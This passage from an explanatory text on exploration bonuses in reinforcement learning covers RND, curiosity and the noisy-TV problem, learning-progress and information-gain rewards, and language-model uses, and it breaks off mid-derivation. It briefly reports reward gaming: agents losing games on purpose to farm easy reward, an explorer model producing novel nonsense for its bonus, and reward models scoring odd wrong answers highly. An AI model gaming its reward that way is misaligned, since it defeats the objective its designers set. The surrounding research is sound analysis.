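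RND needs two kinds of normalization to work well. The size of the prediction error varies between games and over the course of training, so RND divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the total bonus. It also normalizes each observation by subtracting the running mean, dividing by the running standard deviation and clipping extreme values. This matters because the target network's weights are frozen, so it can't adapt to inputs that are too large or too small, as an ordinary network can. Without normalization, the target's output might hardly change from one observation to the next.

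The agent also learns two separate values, one for future task reward and one for future bonuses, and adds them together. These are two outputs of the same network, called "value heads". Burda and colleagues separated them so that they could treat the end of a game differently for each. The value of future bonuses carries on into the next game. If it stopped at "game over", an agent attempting a difficult jump towards what may be a secret room would lose all future bonuses by failing, and might become too cautious. The value of future task reward stops when the game ends, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose the game on purpose and repeat the cycle forever.

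The two values can also use different discount factors. The best agents used 0.999 for task reward and 0.99 for the bonus, so they planned further ahead for points than for novelty. Separating the values did not itself improve performance, since a single value for the summed reward did slightly better when both kinds of reward stopped at the end of the game.

### Four reasons for a prediction error

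A large prediction error does not always mean that an observation is new. Burda and colleagues distinguish four causes:

- **Too little data.** The predictor has seen few similar examples.
- **Randomness.** The correct answer is partly random, so no amount of practice will make it predictable.
- **A mismatch between predictor and problem.** The predictor lacks some necessary information or is too simple to represent the answer.
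- **Imperfect training.** A better predictor exists, but the training process fails to find it.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of data. RND is designed to avoid error from randomness and from a predictor that can't represent its target. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, and the designer can choose a predictor capable of representing it. Error from imperfect training remains. An agent rewarded for its error in predicting the next frame has no such protection against randomness, which causes the noisy-TV problem.

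However, RND removes randomness only from the prediction target, not from the observations. If random events keep producing unfamiliar images, the predictor keeps receiving inputs it has had little training on. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a small map. The agent earned task reward by standing at a spot near the top, while red dots appeared at random places along the bottom corridor in every episode. The dots continued to generate an RND bonus throughout training, and the RND agent earned less task reward than an agent with no bonus.

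### How fast the bonus falls

The designer chooses how fast a count bonus falls, but the rate at which RND's bonus falls depends on how the predictor learns. Lobel and colleagues measured this rate in a grid of 42 by 42 cells, which the agent saw only as images while the software kept exact visit counts. After 100,000 steps, they compared each method's bonus with the ideal 1/√N. RND's bonus followed the general trend but with a lot of scatter, and at high counts it fell more sharply than 1/√N. Pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, a stronger image model than the one used in 2016, did worse, giving the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times.

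A steep fall in the bonus matters most when outcomes are random, as in Kolter and Ng's example, where an agent settles on the worse action. The result here means that the guarantees for 1/√N bonuses don't automatically apply to RND, though one environment is not enough to show that RND generally fails in that way.

Lobel and colleagues' own method recovers counts from coin flips. Each time the agent visits a state, the software flips a coin and records +1 or −1 as the label for that visit. A network is trained to predict the label from the state. Because the flips are random, the best it can do is output the average of the state's labels. After one visit, this average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After three visits, the average is ±1 if all three flips agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and ±1/3 otherwise, so the expected square is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 1/9 = 1/3. In general, the expected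 square after N visits is 1/N.

A single coin gives a noisy estimate, so the network predicts many coins at once and averages the squares. The bonus is the square root of that average. An untrained network tends to output numbers near zero, which would make a new state look very familiar, so Lobel and colleagues add a fixed random network to the output, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. They also train more often on rare states.

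In the grid, the coin-flip bonus closely matched the ideal. It did about as well as RND when the grid had no randomness, and outperformed RND by more as the software replaced more of the agent's actions with random ones. It also beat RND on six of nine simulated robot-arm tasks and tied on one. On the standard version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, all the bonuses scored about the same, but coin flips did better than RND when Lobel and colleagues made the controls more random.

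### The Atari results of 2018

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with sparse rewards. They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a bonus. PPO adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, many times more than the pseudo-count agent had.

| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Average human |
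|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished the level. The bonus made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and agents scored no points in *Pitfall!* with or without it.

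Other agents played *Montezuma's Revenge* for the bonus alone, without the game's score as reward. One run found 21 rooms. The agents still scored points, because a player has to pick up keys and open doors to reach new rooms, and four out of five runs in the best setting reached 6,700 points at some stage. But they did not keep scoring at that level. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent had no incentive to keep using the same objects once doing so had become repetitive. In this case, a behaviour the bonus had encouraged faded during training as the bonus for it shrank.

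Agents that received both rewards often began playing with dangerous objects once they had collected all the task reward they could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They suggest that these situations remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so the predictor gets little training on them and the bonus stays high.

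The agent was still receiving the bonus while it played, so a simpler explanation than a taste for danger is that near-misses were the best remaining source of reward. Burda and colleagues noticed the behaviour while watching the agents, but did not measure how common it was or switch off the bonus to see whether the agent would stop.

RND also had trouble with plans that required giving up an immediate reward. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. To finish the level, the player must open the two final doors, which means leaving two easier doors shut even though opening them would bring points at once. The RND agent discovered this only rarely and by accident, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

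### How much of the gain came from the bonus

The 2016 and 2018 agents differed in their learning algorithms and amount of training as well as their bonuses, so their scores do not show which bonus is better. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and trained each agent for 200 million frames. A longer version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), extended the comparison to 60 games.

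In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count all averaged close to 5,000 points, far above an ε-greedy agent. RND, from 2018, did no better than the pseudo-count method from 2016. In the six other games with sparse rewards, the ε-greedy agent did about as well as the agents with bonuses, and in *Gravitar* it did better. Researchers had classed these games as hard because DQN failed at them, but a stronger learner could do reasonably well without a bonus.

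On easy games, pseudo-counts from the older image model usually lowered the score, while RND roughly matched ε-greedy. Across all 60 games, bonuses improved performance on a few and worsened it by about as much on others. Ali Taïga and colleagues also tuned the bonuses on easier games and extended training to a billion frames, but neither changed the overall result. RND was the only bonus to benefit from the longer training in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

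The benchmark tested only part of Burda and colleagues' agent. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that they used RND's bonus but left out other techniques that had been critical to the original score. They also suggest that Rainbow may have made the bonuses redundant. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often than ordinary ones, so it can learn from a rare event without the agent having to return to it. Other researchers had moved away from relying on a bonus alone. By 2019 Go-Explore, which first finds high-scoring routes and then trains a policy to follow them, had reached 400,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

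Chen and colleagues, whose 2022 paper includes the map with the random dots, confirmed the benchmark's result and also responded to it. They compared RND with PPO alone on 61 Atari games. The probability that a run with RND beat a run with PPO alone was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.52, so a run with the bonus was about as likely to lose as to win.

They attributed this to a fixed bonus weight that suits some games and not others. Their method, EIPO, trains one policy on task reward alone and another on task reward plus bonus. EIPO gives task reward more weight when the second policy collects less of it than the first, and gives the bonus more weight when the second policy collects more. This raised the probability of beating PPO to 0.65, and EIPO did at least as well as ordinary RND on the games where the bonus had already helped.

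Fading the bonus out on a fixed schedule, the usual remedy, also worked better than keeping it constant. But EIPO beat the fixed schedule with probability 0.59, partly because the best schedule differed between games. In *Carnival*, the agent's score jumped near the end of training, just as EIPO was giving novelty more weight again. A designer who phases the bonus out too early could miss such gains.

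More recent results also depend heavily on the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares agents with and without episodic bonuses on tasks that require memory. On one task, an agent that never sustained success without bonuses did so reliably with them. On another, bonuses cut the training that one type of network needed from 12.6 million steps to 0.7 million. On a third, they made little or no difference when reward was sparse and slightly lowered the chance of doing better when it was frequent.

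### Novelty bonuses for language models

Counting exact repeats fails for language models, as it does for images, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) and *Count Counts* (2025) therefore use coin-flip counts as a training bonus. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies them to a search through reasoning steps.

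*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) used RND to train models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The predictor and target took the model's internal activations as input, averaged over each answer. Adding this bonus directly to the reward made the answers more varied, but it slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics and damaged the model's general knowledge. The task reward could not prevent this damage because it depended only on mathematics performance.

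Punjwani and Goldblum then gave the bonus to a separate explorer model. They trained a student model only on the explorer's correct, reasonably short answers, then rewarded the student for correctness alone. The student never received a novelty bonus, and it outperformed a model that had trained without one for four times as many steps. The explorer earned the bonus only for correct answers. When every answer earned it, training became unstable because the explorer could raise its reward by producing novel nonsense.

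### The same signal with a minus sign

Prediction error measures how unfamiliar something is, and the designer decides whether unfamiliarity is good or bad by adding the error to the reward or subtracting it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract it to help a language model choose between its own answers.

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. A larger N gives more answers to choose from, but accuracy can still fall because the reward model is reliable only on typical answers. As N grows, so does the number of unusual answers, some of which get high scores for the wrong reasons.

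Yu and colleagues train a predictor on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal activations. They then score each answer as

reward-model score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues also tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers reasoning outside mathematics. In the table below, each cell gives the highest accuracy for any N, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

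| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall in accuracy on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th of 1,000 and raised a correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

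Yu and colleagues also tried a random target, as in ordinary RND. In their test on GSM8K with λ = 0.8, accuracy with 512 answers was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the predictor was trained to imitate the reward model and 71.2% with no penalty. They argue that random features do not reflect what matters for the task, so an answer can have a low prediction error even when the reward model scores it wrongly.

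## Curiosity as prediction error, and the noisy-TV problem

RND treats a large prediction error as a sign that an observation is rare. An older kind of bonus, prediction-error curiosity, uses the error more directly, to reward surprise rather than rarity. The agent predicts what its action will lead to and receives the size of its error as extra reward.

An observation is rare if the agent has seldom seen it before, and surprising if the agent did not expect it at that moment. The result of a coin toss isn't rare to an agent that has seen thousands of tosses, but the agent still can't predict it. A room that the agent has never entered is rare, even if the agent knows which door leads there and so expects to see it. *Novelty is not surprise*, a 2021 study of how people explore, makes the same distinction. A novelty-seeker prefers actions that lead to seldom-visited states, even when it knows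 where they lead. In the study's multi-step task, novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than surprise-seeking did.

### From Schmidhuber to the intrinsic curiosity module

Rewarding an agent for prediction error goes back to Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The agent has a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the agent earns reward whenever the prediction is wrong. As the model learns to predict a situation, the reward for that situation shrinks, and the agent becomes "bored" and moves on to something it can't yet predict.

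When observations are images, rewarding an agent for errors in predicting every pixel of the next frame can keep it watching changes that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves make no difference to what it does. They divide the changes an agent can observe into those it controls, those it can't control but that affect it (such as another driver's car), and those it neither controls nor is affected by. A good measure of curiosity should respond to the first two and ignore the third.

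Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) has three parts. The encoder φ turns each observation into a list of 288 numbers, called features. The inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. The forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features:

predicted features = f(φ(s), a)

bonus = (η/2) × ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

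Here η sets the size of the bonus, and the double bars denote the distance between the two lists. Training adjusts the encoder so that the inverse model can identify the action. Blowing leaves give no clue to whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The inverse model also rules out the trivial solution of giving every observation the same features, because it couldn't identify the action from them.

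Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room map built on the game *Doom*, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned to find the vest, while ICM always did. A version that predicted pixels also succeeded. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded fully in two runs out of three and the other two agents never did. In another test from the shorter distance, with white noise covering 40% of the image, ICM still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel version did much worse.

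The noise in that test did not depend on the agent's actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that ICM's features fail when the agent can control the noise with a remote. If pressing a button changes the picture, the change reveals that the agent pressed it. Training therefore encourages the encoder to represent the screen, and the forward model must then predict something random.

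### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

Suppose that an agent tosses a fair coin, records heads as 1 and tails as 0, and predicts the number p each time. Its average squared error is

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

The second term arises because the agent does not yet know that the coin is fair. With enough tosses, p approaches 0.5 and this term disappears. Uncertainty that more data can remove is called epistemic. The remaining 0.25 comes from the randomness of the coin itself, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data reduces it. An agent that receives its squared error as a bonus therefore gets 0.25 per toss on average for as long as it keeps tossing. A count bonus of 1/√N for the same action would fall to 0.01 after 10,000 tosses.

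In the noisy-TV problem, a source of randomness like this one captures a curious agent. Pathak and colleagues credit the example of a television showing white noise to Schmidhuber (2010). Each picture of white noise is rare as well as surprising, because the same one almost never appears twice, so the television can also capture an agent that counts exact images. The coin would not capture that agent.

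An agent can get stuck in the same way even when the outcome isn't truly random. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note that a mismatched predictor or imperfect training, two other causes of error from the previous section, can also cause this problem.

### The television in the maze

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents that predicted pixels did badly. Agents with inverse-dynamics features, as in ICM, outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with a fixed random encoder did so in 70%. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and so harder to predict. Losing returns the agent to the intact wall, which it can already predict well.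 The agent therefore had a reason to play well even though it was not rewarded for points. When two curious agents played each other at *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software.

Burda and colleagues saw no noisy-TV effect in these games, so they set up a test for it in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from its start. The agent never found the goal with the task reward alone, but it typically learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently despite the television.

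The effect did appear in a game later that year, in the RND paper. For comparison with RND, Burda and colleagues trained an agent whose predictor used the current observation and action to predict random features of the next observation. This agent scored only 400 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, less than a sixth of the score of the agent with no bonus. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

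The reason was that the software sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, a source of randomness that researchers often build into these tests. An agent at the edge of a room therefore can't predict whether its next step will take it across. The two possible next screens look completely different, so the prediction error stays large however often the agent visits the doorway. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye*, where this agent scored only 33, and in *Pitfall!*. In *Venture* the two bonuses did about equally well.

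### First remedy: a target without randomness

RND avoids the doorway trap. Once the agent has seen both rooms often, the errors for both are small, even though the agent can't tell which room will come next.

This remedy can fail when the random source keeps producing unfamiliar observations, as the map with randomly placed red dots showed. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tests this more directly in a 3D maze where the agent carries the television with it and can watch at any time. Watching produced the largest RND bonus of the situations measured. RND did not outperform an agent with no bonus, but a version with an added memory module did, by a small margin.

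### Second remedy: rewarding progress

Schmidhuber identified the flaw in prediction-error curiosity in the same year. In a second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he proposed rewarding improvement in the world model's predictions instead of their error. An agent then earns nothing for situations it has mastered or can't learn. He tested this in a world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

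However, progress is hard to measure. One simple method is to compare the model's error on an observation before and after the model learns from it. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, the coin lands heads, and the update raises the probability to 0.55. The squared error for that toss falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. This method counts the drop as progress, even though the model is no better at predicting the next toss. Updates of this size would keep giving the agent a small reward after every toss.

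Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, address this with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

bonus = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

The current model has not yet trained on the observation used to test it, so memorizing one toss does not raise the bonus. For a learnable transition whose error falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. For pure noise, the two terms are about equal on average. Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has gained no information, and that a larger information gain guarantees a larger minimum bonus. The proof assumes that random errors follow the same bell curve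 everywhere, which is not true of the coin, for instance.

The first test used images of handwritten digits. One starting image always led to the same next image, and another led to a random one. LPM's bonus for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, a method that predicts the amount of noise and subtracts it from the error, needed about 400 steps and gave the random transition a larger bonus in the meantime.

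They then tested exploration without task reward in a 3D maze with 2,176 places, averaging over ten runs. When one wall showed random pixels, LPM visited 1,434 places, more than any other method. It also came first, with 1,340, when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood still. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better than LPM.

A test with a car in a valley shows the drawback of robustness more clearly. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table shows the share of position-and-speed combinations that agents reached with five of the seven methods, averaged over five runs.

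| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

When Hou and colleagues added noise, exploration fell least with LPM, but four of the other methods explored more than LPM without noise. Exploration fell most with the inverse-dynamics features used in ICM, as expected when the agent controls the noise. LPM also scored highest in four of six Atari comparisons. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began scoring within 20 million steps, while RND had not scored by then.

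### Subtracting the error that will remain

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from the improvement in the model's predictions across everything the agent has seen so far. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history after every step, but most of the terms cancel when the improvements are added up. If the error on one transition falls from 8 to 5, then to 3 and finally to 2, the improvements of 3, 2 and 1 add up to 6, which is the first error minus the last. The paper therefore rewards the agent for the model's current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

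The agent can't compute that final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update to the world model, the critic learns to predict the remaining error. For the coin, the critic's prediction should soon be close to the world model's actual error, and the bonus falls to about zero. The critic only has to learn how unpredictable something is, which is easier than learning to predict it. Schmidhuber's two rewards are special cases of this formula. The first sets the estimate to zero, and the second sets it to the error after one update.

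Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 zeros and ones, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. Agents moved around for 35,000 steps, and the test measured how well their world models had learned the fixed patterns. The table gives the average error over five runs.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half |
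|---|---|
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| RND applied to the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Low visit count | 5.59 |
| RND applied to the pattern | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every digit would have an error of 7.07, so the agent with the raw-error bonus learned nothing useful about the learnable half. RND did almost as badly when given the patterns, but did well when given only positions, which contain no noise. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent with the critic spent 71% of its time in the learnable half. An agent given the true noise level spent 95% of its time there and reached an error of 1.74.

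The one-update measure of progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in a single measurement, which LPM and the critic both try to reduce by averaging. They say visit counts did poorly because they don't account for whether a cell is learnable. This can't be the whole explanation, since random moves don't account for it either. The grid is also unusually easy for a random walk because it has no walls. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the critic on images or games.

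### Third remedy: rewarding information

Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. The first toss has a one-in-four chance of landing tails, which would prove the coin is fair. If it lands heads, the agent should consider the two-headed coin twice as likely as the fair one, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 1 − ¾ × 0.92, or about 0.31 bits. Once the agent is sure that the coin is fair, further tosses bring no information gain, even though it still can't predict them.

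*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that bonuses of this kind converge to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment. They are hard to compute because the agent must track the probability of each possible model of its environment, which a large network can only approximate. One common approximation is the disagreement among several trained models, mentioned in the section on optimism. In principle, the models should come to agree that a fair coin averages 0.5. In the car test, however, disagreement still lost a third of its coverage when the agent could produce noise, though prediction error lost much more.

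### The alarm environment

In the first section, a count bonus led an agent to play with a machine's display instead of inspecting the machine to learn whether its alarm would ever ring. Viteri and colleagues use the same machine to compare other bonuses. The agent can hear the alarm whichever option it chooses. They assume the agent assigns probability ½ to the alarm never ringing and, if it does ring, treats each successive delay as half as likely as the one before.

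After the first step, the agent sees the display and the alarm in turn. An agent that inspected sees the same observation almost all the time, so if the count bonus is 1/√N, its total bonus over H steps grows roughly as 2√H. An agent that plays can earn about 3.4√H.

Rewarding surprise leads to the same choice. The first observation carries the same number of bits of surprise either way, because the agent sees one of four equally likely labels, but part of the label is informative only if the agent inspects. After that, an active display produces one bit of surprise every second step, since its colour depends on a fair coin, and a blank display produces none. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing this reward always skips the inspection at every discount factor below 1. The same holds for empowerment, a bonus for control over future observations, because the playing agent can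 keep changing the digit on the display.

Information gain avoids the trap if the agent discounts later rewards or adds them up over a limited number of steps, because inspection brings information sooner and so earns more. If the agent instead adds up its gains forever without discounting, every policy earns the same two bits. An agent that skipped the inspection but has heard nothing for a very long time is almost certain, though never completely certain, that the alarm will never ring, so on average it ends up learning as much. Brier gain, a related reward equal to the squared change in the agent's probabilities, behaves the same way.

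Other rewards for changes in belief lead the agent to inspect here but fail elsewhere. Suppose there are 16 equally likely possibilities, identified by four yes-or-no facts. One action reveals all four facts at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the agent earns 1.875 for learning all four facts at once. It earns 1 for each fact it learns separately, or 3 in total, so it prefers the action that never reveals the fourth fact.

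Viteri and colleagues also prove a guarantee for information gain and Brier gain when either is summed without discounting. If the environment could work in only finitely many ways, and the agent gives each some probability from the start, a policy that acquires strictly better evidence always earns a higher total. The guarantee doesn't cover the alarm, because its delay could be any whole number. The result also assumes that the agent can calculate these probabilities exactly.

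### People in a random region

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people get stuck in a similar way. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by choosing one of three disks below each image. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent people back towards the start. From the fourth image on the path, one disk led into a region of 50 images that contained no reward. There, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path.

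Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. The researchers had made two of the goals extremely unlikely to be reached, so in practice participants could find only one. Its value was assigned at random. The analysis covered 57 of the 63 people recruited.

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps, but the share of time they spent in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points between the first half and the second. In later searches, people who had found the 2-franc goal spent the most time in the random region. Their searches didn't get shorter with repetition, whereas simulated agents seeking information gain explored less over time. Being lost doesn't fully explain this, because in a test at the end, 30 of the 57 participants correctly reconstructed the whole route from the traps to the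 last image before the goal.

The 2-franc group knew that better goals existed, so their persistence doesn't by itself show that they valued novelty for its own sake. The 4-franc group had nothing more to gain, and some of them still explored the random region, though less than the 2-franc group did. When Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted models to all the choices, a novelty-seeking model did better than models based on surprise or information gain. People appear to have been drawn to the region more because they had seldom seen each image than because they couldn't predict which would come next.

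### Optimism that visits do not correct

In the two-action example from the section on optimism, each visit brought an optimistic value closer to the true reward. With prediction-error curiosity, this correction fails when the outcome is random. An agent that tosses the coin at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 1, can expect a total discounted bonus of 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 25. This value is far too high as an estimate of the task reward, which is zero, but further learning will not lower it because the agent keeps receiving the bonus.

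Making the bonus smaller reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.01, tossing the coin forever is worth 0.25. Suppose the agent could instead walk to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Discounting reduces the value of that goal by 1% for each extra step, so the agent will go there if the goal is at most 138 steps away. If it is farther, the best policy for the combined reward is to stay and toss the coin, even if the agent knows where the goal is.

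## When seeking novelty serves the task, and when it changes the task

The agent that tosses a coin forever is following the best policy for the reward it receives, so the fault lies in the reward. To judge a bonus, it helps to compare its size with how much the new knowledge would increase task reward.

### What an ideal explorer would value

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) starts from an agent that explores perfectly. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the agent begins with a probability for each environment it might be in, and its state combines its physical situation with the history of its observations, actions and rewards. Standing at a crossroads after studying a map is therefore a different state from standing there without having seen one. Studying the map changes the agent's state, just as walking does, so the agent can use ordinary planning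 to decide whether to spend time on it. This agent needs no bonus, because it explores exactly when exploring raises its expected task reward.

The paper's example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21, and crawling to a nearby bush subtracts 5. There is a 10% chance that the bush is the better source of food. If the caterpillar gives later rewards enough weight, it should check the bush, since it can stay there if it finds food and otherwise return to the weed permanently. If it discounts the future heavily, it should eat the weed without checking the bush.

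Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state s with history h into two parts:

value of opportunity = V\*(s, h₀)

value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

V\* is the total task reward the ideal agent can expect, and h₀ is the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical situation would be worth if it had only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much that worth changes because of what the agent has learned since. Finding a stretch of maze empty has some value of information because it narrows the search, while watching hours of random television has none.

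Planning over every possible history is rarely practical, because the number of histories multiplies with each step. Common learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, and a bonus is a rough substitute for doing so. Lidayan and colleagues classify visit counts, prediction error and information gain as signals of the value of information, and a reward for being close to a goal as a signal of the value of opportunity.

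### One look, two values

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor to two doors and can open only one of them. The right door hides 10 points or nothing, with equal probability. On the way, the agent can stop at a window and see what is behind the right door, but stopping costs 1 point and it can't come back later. The left door pays a known amount, which is 5 in one version of the corridor and 12 in another. (Discounting is left out.)

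| | Left door pays 5 | Left door pays 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at the doors without looking | 5 | 12 |
| Expected reward at the doors after looking | 7.5 | 12 |
| Average value of information | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total after paying for the look | 6.5 | 11 |
| Total with a novelty bonus of 2 for looking | 8.5 | 13 |

When the left door gives 5 points, an agent that looks takes the 10 points if they are there and the 5 otherwise. Looking gains the agent 2.5 points on average and uses up only 1, so it should stop to look. When the left door gives 12, the agent will open it whatever it sees, so looking just loses it a point.

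The view through the window is equally new in both corridors, so a count bonus is the same in both. With a bonus of 2, the agent stops at the window even when the left door gives a reward of 12, because stopping raises its total from 12 to 13. Rewarding information gain leads to the same mistake, since looking answers one yes-or-no question in either corridor. A bonus below 1 would solve the problem here, but the right size depends on each environment's penalties and rewards, which the designer usually doesn't know.

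### Which environments suit which kind of curiosity

A bonus that ignores what information is worth can still work well if it suits the environment. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that each sought one of six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment. They generated mazes of 100 states, including four rooms of 16 states each, and gave some rooms special properties. They measured how quickly each agent discovered all the states, how accurately it learned where actions led, and how evenly it visited the states.

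| Feature of the environment | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|
| Many one-way routes lead back into one room | Novelty discovers states fastest. Agents seeking surprise or information gain try every action and keep ending up in the room. |
| Many one-way routes lead out of one room | Surprise and information gain give the more accurate model, which requires returning to that room often. |
| Moves in one room are partly random | Surprise keeps the agent in that room, so its visits are uneven. |
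| Corridors branch often | Novelty does poorly, because the agent may head for a rarely visited state and leave other actions untried. |

Gruaz and colleagues also tested how quickly agents reached a task reward in 135 types of environment. Information gain worked best when the reward was present from the beginning, and when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told where the reward was. Novelty worked best when the reward appeared late and without notice. A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result in all three cases.

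Novelty helped with late rewards because the study defined it in a way that doesn't fade with time. The reward for entering a state was −log p, where p is the share of past visits that went to that state. An agent that visits 100 states equally often keeps earning about 4.6 per step. A reward for information gain eventually falls to zero, and the agent then moves at random. So a lasting novelty reward can serve the task if the world may change. However, the agents pursued only their intrinsic reward while searching, so they never had to give up task reward for it.

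### A bonus that cancels itself out

The corridor with the 12-point door shows a bonus changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of bonus that can't do this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see the effect, add up the discounted bonuses along a path that starts in s₀:

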